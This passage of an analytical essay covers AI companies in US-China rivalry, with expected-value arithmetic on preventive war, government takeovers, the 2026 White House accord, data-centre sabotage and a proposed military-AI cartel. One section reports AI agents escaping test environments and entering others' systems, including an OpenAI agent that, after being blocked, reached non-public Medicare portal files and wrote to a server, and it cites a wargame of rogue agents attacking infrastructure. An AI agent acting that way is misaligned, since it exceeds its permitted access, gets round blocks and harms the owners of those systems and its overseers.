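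A takeover could also provoke the attack that the government hoped to deter. In the example above, Chinese leaders held back because they saw only a 60 percent chance that Washington could use the company's lead. If a takeover raised that to 95 percent, their expected gain from attacking would rise from about 22 to 34, more than the 30 they would lose in a war. The technology would not have changed, but the American government would have gained power in one step, and Powell argues that sudden steps leave no time to bargain. If Chinese leaders saw a takeover coming, they might attack before it happened.

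This is an inference from Powell's theory, and nobody has tested it on AI companies. It suggests that a government worried about provoking a rival should extend its control over a company gradually and openly, though a government that feared losing control of the company would want to act quickly and secretly.

### How China's arrangements differ

Mueller describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled than America's but gives no details. Chinese law gives the state broad powers over companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The government has also acted suddenly against large companies. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from selling shares to the public two days before trading was due to begin.

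China's leading models still come from commercial businesses such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the government's power to give them orders doesn't guarantee good results. Officials may not understand what a company has built, and its managers may tell them what they want to hear. A company that publishes a model's weights also makes the model available to foreigners, whatever its government later wants to do with it.

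Even so, American leaders would probably have less doubt that Beijing could use a Chinese company's lead. If they put the chance at 90 percent and kept the Chinese leaders' other estimates from the example, their expected gain from attacking would be about 32, slightly more than the cost. A Chinese company's lead could therefore look more threatening to Washington than an American company's equal lead would look to Beijing. No source measures how either government judges the other's control over its companies, so the size of this difference is a guess.

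### Promises on behalf of companies

Beijing might also find it easier than Washington to make promises for its companies. An American president who wanted to reassure China would have to promise restraint by businesses he doesn't run. They may not have told him about their best models, and he can't give a convincing assurance about models he doesn't know exist. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect commercial incentives to keep major breakthroughs public, but this looks less certain now that companies hold some of their strongest models internally for months.

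The closest thing to a joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection that the companies agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
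- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest.

The accord created no new legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord did not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

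If the companies keep their word, the accord could make China less afraid that an American company will lose control of its AI. It offers little reassurance about what the United States would do with AI that worked perfectly. None of the four layers would prevent the government from using a lead to threaten a rival, and China has no way to punish a company that breaks its promise. The accord also depends on even the least reliable company keeping its promise. If each of the six had an independent 90 percent chance of doing so, there would be a 53 percent chance that all of them did.

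Private ownership could, however, make American restraint more believable. If a company could refuse to help with an attack on another country's independence, perhaps through the model specifications that Patell and Guest suggest, that country would have some protection if a new president abandoned restraint.

The Anthropic dispute is discouraging evidence for this idea, because the government responded to a company's limits by excluding it. A refusal would also fail to restrain the government if a competitor could supply something nearly as good. If three companies had suitable models and each had an independent 40 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all three would refuse is only about 6 percent.

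Companies may be more useful when a government wants to back down. Delaney thinks the United States could give way to Chinese threats without admitting it, by saying it had slowed down because of its own safety worries. Companies have already paused training for safety reasons, so another pause would not look like surrender. But China would have trouble knowing whether its threats had worked, and might think sabotage had caused a pause the company had planned anyway.

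### Attacks on private property

An attacker has to guess whether the victim's government will treat damage to a company as a crime or as an attack on the country. In 2014 hackers that the US government linked to North Korea broke into Sony Pictures, destroyed data and published private files. President Obama called this "cyber vandalism", not an act of war, and responded with sanctions.

A large AI data centre is different because hospitals, banks and armed forces may depend on it. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack may seem more escalatory than the attacker intended. Suppose an attacker expects to lose 5 if the victim treats the attack as a crime and 80 if the victim treats it as an attack on the nation. The expected loss is 12.5 if the chance of the harsher response is 10 percent, and 35 if it is 40 percent. An attacker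 that expected to gain 22 would go ahead on the first estimate and hold back on the second. The Sony case is little help in choosing between the two estimates.

Foreign customers add to the uncertainty. A German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing almost 1,200 people, including 128 Americans. The deaths turned many Americans against Germany, although the United States did not enter the First World War until 1917. A strike on an American company's data centre could similarly harm people in countries that had no part in the dispute. Fear of angering those countries would deter an attacker only if it knew who used the data centre, and companies rarely disclose that.

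Delaney suggests that people who want the threat of sabotage to restrain the AI race should want companies to build data centres in remote places, away from important military and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. In practice, companies choose sites largely for cheap land, electricity and fast connections.

Protection raises a similar problem. Mueller expects companies to resist measures that make them less efficient unless someone convinces them of the need. Suppose protecting a data centre would cost its owner $2 billion and reduce expected losses by $500 million for the owner and $5 billion for the country. The country would gain, but the company would not pay for the work without a subsidy or a government order.

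### Could a company's accident look like an attack?

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had gone outside the systems they were supposed to work in. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents.

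The case most relevant to relations between states happened in Australia. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine entered a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the portal first blocked the agent from some of the information it requested. The agent then reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, though the Australian government believes the agent saw no personal information.

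OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August. On 10 September, it told the agency that runs the portal, in an email to a public mailbox. The agency informed Australia's signals intelligence service five days later. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's systems had failed to detect anything. OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

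The agent may not have hacked the portal. Alexander Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived versions of the site's code directed visitors to an address that required no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told him it was unclear whether the incident was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has released the agent's activity logs, which could settle the question.

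Nobody seems to have mistaken the incident for a foreign attack, since nobody in the Australian government noticed it until OpenAI wrote to them. Australia is also an American ally. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, and Chinese security staff had found the intruder in June, they would have seen an American system entering a state network and writing files there. For 54 days, even OpenAI could not have told them it was an accident. The American government might have truthfully denied knowing about it, but Beijing would have had little reason to believe the denial.

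That scenario is hypothetical, but an exercise gives some idea of what could follow. Starting in the spring of 2025, Predd and colleagues ran four sessions in which participants advised the American president during a simulated cyberattack. It hit vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible, but a week later in the story, participants learned that AI agents had acted outside anyone's control.

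Participants said that if China had launched the attack, it would be an act of war, and the United States should move to prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought the United States could not do both, so a wrong guess could make an enemy of the country whose help it most needed. They also recognised that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for much of its information about the AI's behaviour.

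The imaginary attack was far worse than anything companies disclosed in 2026. A government that found an intruder in a statistics portal would have time to investigate, but the danger is greater during a crisis. If China and the United States were already close to fighting over Taiwan, an agent that wandered into a military supplier's network might look like preparation for an attack.

Frequent accidents would also change how governments interpret real attacks. Suppose foreign AI agents enter a government's systems 100 times, in 80 state attacks and 20 accidents. If accidents became ten times as common and attacks stayed the same, about 71 percent of intrusions would be accidents. Governments would have good reason to react more calmly to each intrusion, but attacking states could more plausibly claim that their attacks were accidents.

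In the earlier example, a secret attack brings a gain of 3, so a victim with a 40 percent chance of holding the attacker responsible needs to threaten a punishment of 7.5 to deter it. If the victim would believe the attacker's excuse that it was an accident half the time, that chance falls to 20 percent and the punishment has to double to 15.

Faster reporting would help with both problems, because a company that discloses an accident within days is easier to believe than one that explains it only after someone else finds it. The White House accord includes a commitment to keep models from hacking other systems, but none of its four layers requires a company to warn a foreign government when a model does so.

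### Windows at home

A government may also worry that one of its own companies will become too powerful to control. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) explores eight possible futures and warns that AGI development by many separate actors could destabilise the world if non-state actors become much more powerful. The futures were chosen for their potential impact, not their likelihood, so the paper gives reason to take this possibility seriously but doesn't show that it is probable.

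The logic of windows implies that the government should act while the company is still weak. Acting would also do the government far less harm than attacking another country. Suppose a government sees a 20 percent chance that a company will outgrow its control, which would do it 100 units of harm. If new laws would prevent this 90 percent of the time and do 10 units of harm themselves, they would avert 18 units of expected harm, so the government should pass them. It would not attack a foreign state over the same 20 percent risk if the attack would do it 30 units of harm.

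The commitment problem is also milder between a government and a domestic company, because courts can enforce their agreements. A company can accept inspections or licence conditions and expect courts to hold both sides to them. Such agreements stop working only if the company expects to become strong enough to ignore the courts.

Even very powerful companies have found it hard to resist government control. The British East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India, yet Parliament brought it under control in stages from 1773, and the Crown took over its territory in 1858. An AI company might grow too quickly for a government to take control so gradually. But it would still need electricity, chips and buildings in places where a government has police and soldiers.

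The Anthropic dispute is not a clear example of this kind of window. One court thought the government acted over a contract term, and the other thought it was retaliating for public criticism. Officials could have had either motive without fearing that the company would outgrow the state. A government in an AI race would also have a reason to leave its strongest company alone, because weakening it could give the lead to a foreign rival.

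Companies may also be tempted to attack each other. Mueller mentions this possibility in a note but doesn't analyse it. Sabotage makes little sense for an ordinary commercial gain. Suppose delaying a competitor by three months would earn a company $2 billion, but the company had a 30 percent chance of being caught and losing $10 billion. On average, it should expect to lose $1 billion. But if the company thought sabotage would raise its chance of lasting dominance by five percentage points, and valued dominance at $200 billion, the expected gain would be $10 billion, against an expected penalty of $3 billion. As with states, an attack looks worthwhile to a company that believes the first to reach AGI will win everything.

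Executives also risk prison for sabotage, and a company can often hire a competitor's researchers instead. There is no public evidence that a company caused any of the 2026 intrusions in order to damage a competitor. Sabotage across borders is a more serious danger for international security. If a Chinese company damaged an American competitor's models for commercial reasons, American officials who think Beijing controls its companies might blame the Chinese state. A state could also disguise its own sabotage as a company's attempt to hurt a competitor.

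### A cartel of states and companies

Because inspecting AI itself would expose too many secrets, Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to set common rules for military AI. These rules would make military systems easier to tell apart from civilian ones.

They point to long-range rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground. Each government had its own reasons for doing this, but the change also made it easier for outsiders to tell which rockets were weapons.

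Cartel members could put verifiable digital marks in their military AI systems, run the systems on special chips and separate networks, and require the systems to produce reasoning that inspectors could follow. Regular audits would check for these features. Members would share advanced military AI only with countries that accepted the same standards, so the rules would spread beyond the cartel. Vaynman and Volpe prefer this to an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone, because other governments and private companies also have important capabilities.

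They give three reasons why companies might join voluntarily:

- Customers may pay more for certified products, as they do for wood from well-managed forests.
- Companies may fear exclusion from a market. The American chemical industry faced possible losses of $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- Governments can provide help that companies can't easily replace, such as the customs checks that support the Kimberley Process against trade in conflict diamonds.

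The events of 2026 offer mixed support. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could be a first step. Vaynman and Volpe note that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, also began with commercial concerns. But every company that signed the accord is American. The Anthropic dispute also shows that the risk of losing government business doesn't always persuade a company. The government used the threat of exclusion there to remove limits on military AI, not to add them.

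Whether a cartel would ease the commitment problem depends on how much a member could gain by cheating. Vaynman and Volpe list three conditions in a note: members must not be able to hide an advantage for long, the advantage must be limited, and the first state to reach AGI must not gain an overwhelming ability to eliminate its adversaries.

For example, suppose membership is worth 1 a year to a state that values each year at 90 percent of the one before. Cheating brings an extra 2 a year until the others discover it and expel the state for good. If discovery takes three years, the state gains 5.4 by cheating and loses 7.3, so it keeps its promise. If discovery takes four years, it gains 6.9 and loses 6.6, so it cheats. If cheating brought an extra 10 a year, even discovery after one year would not deter it. And if cheating made the state dominant, the others could no longer punish it.

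The cartel would therefore work best if AI shifted power slowly and modestly, but in that case states would have little reason for preventive war anyway. It would not make a promise of restraint believable if leaders expected AGI to bring decisive power. Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that it would, since they expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time.

It could still reduce suspicion. A government that trusts the audits has less reason to attack out of fear that a rival has a secret programme. Much would depend on whether China was a member. Mueller thinks even a group that excluded China might reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to moderate American behaviour. But Beijing could just as easily see such a group as an alliance against it.

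The audits would also have to cover general models built for civilian customers. A company could train one with no military mark and no special chips, and its government could start using it for weapons research the next day. To warn a rival in time, auditors would have to examine the company's unreleased models, which would expose the commercial and military secrets that Vaynman and Volpe designed their cartel to protect.
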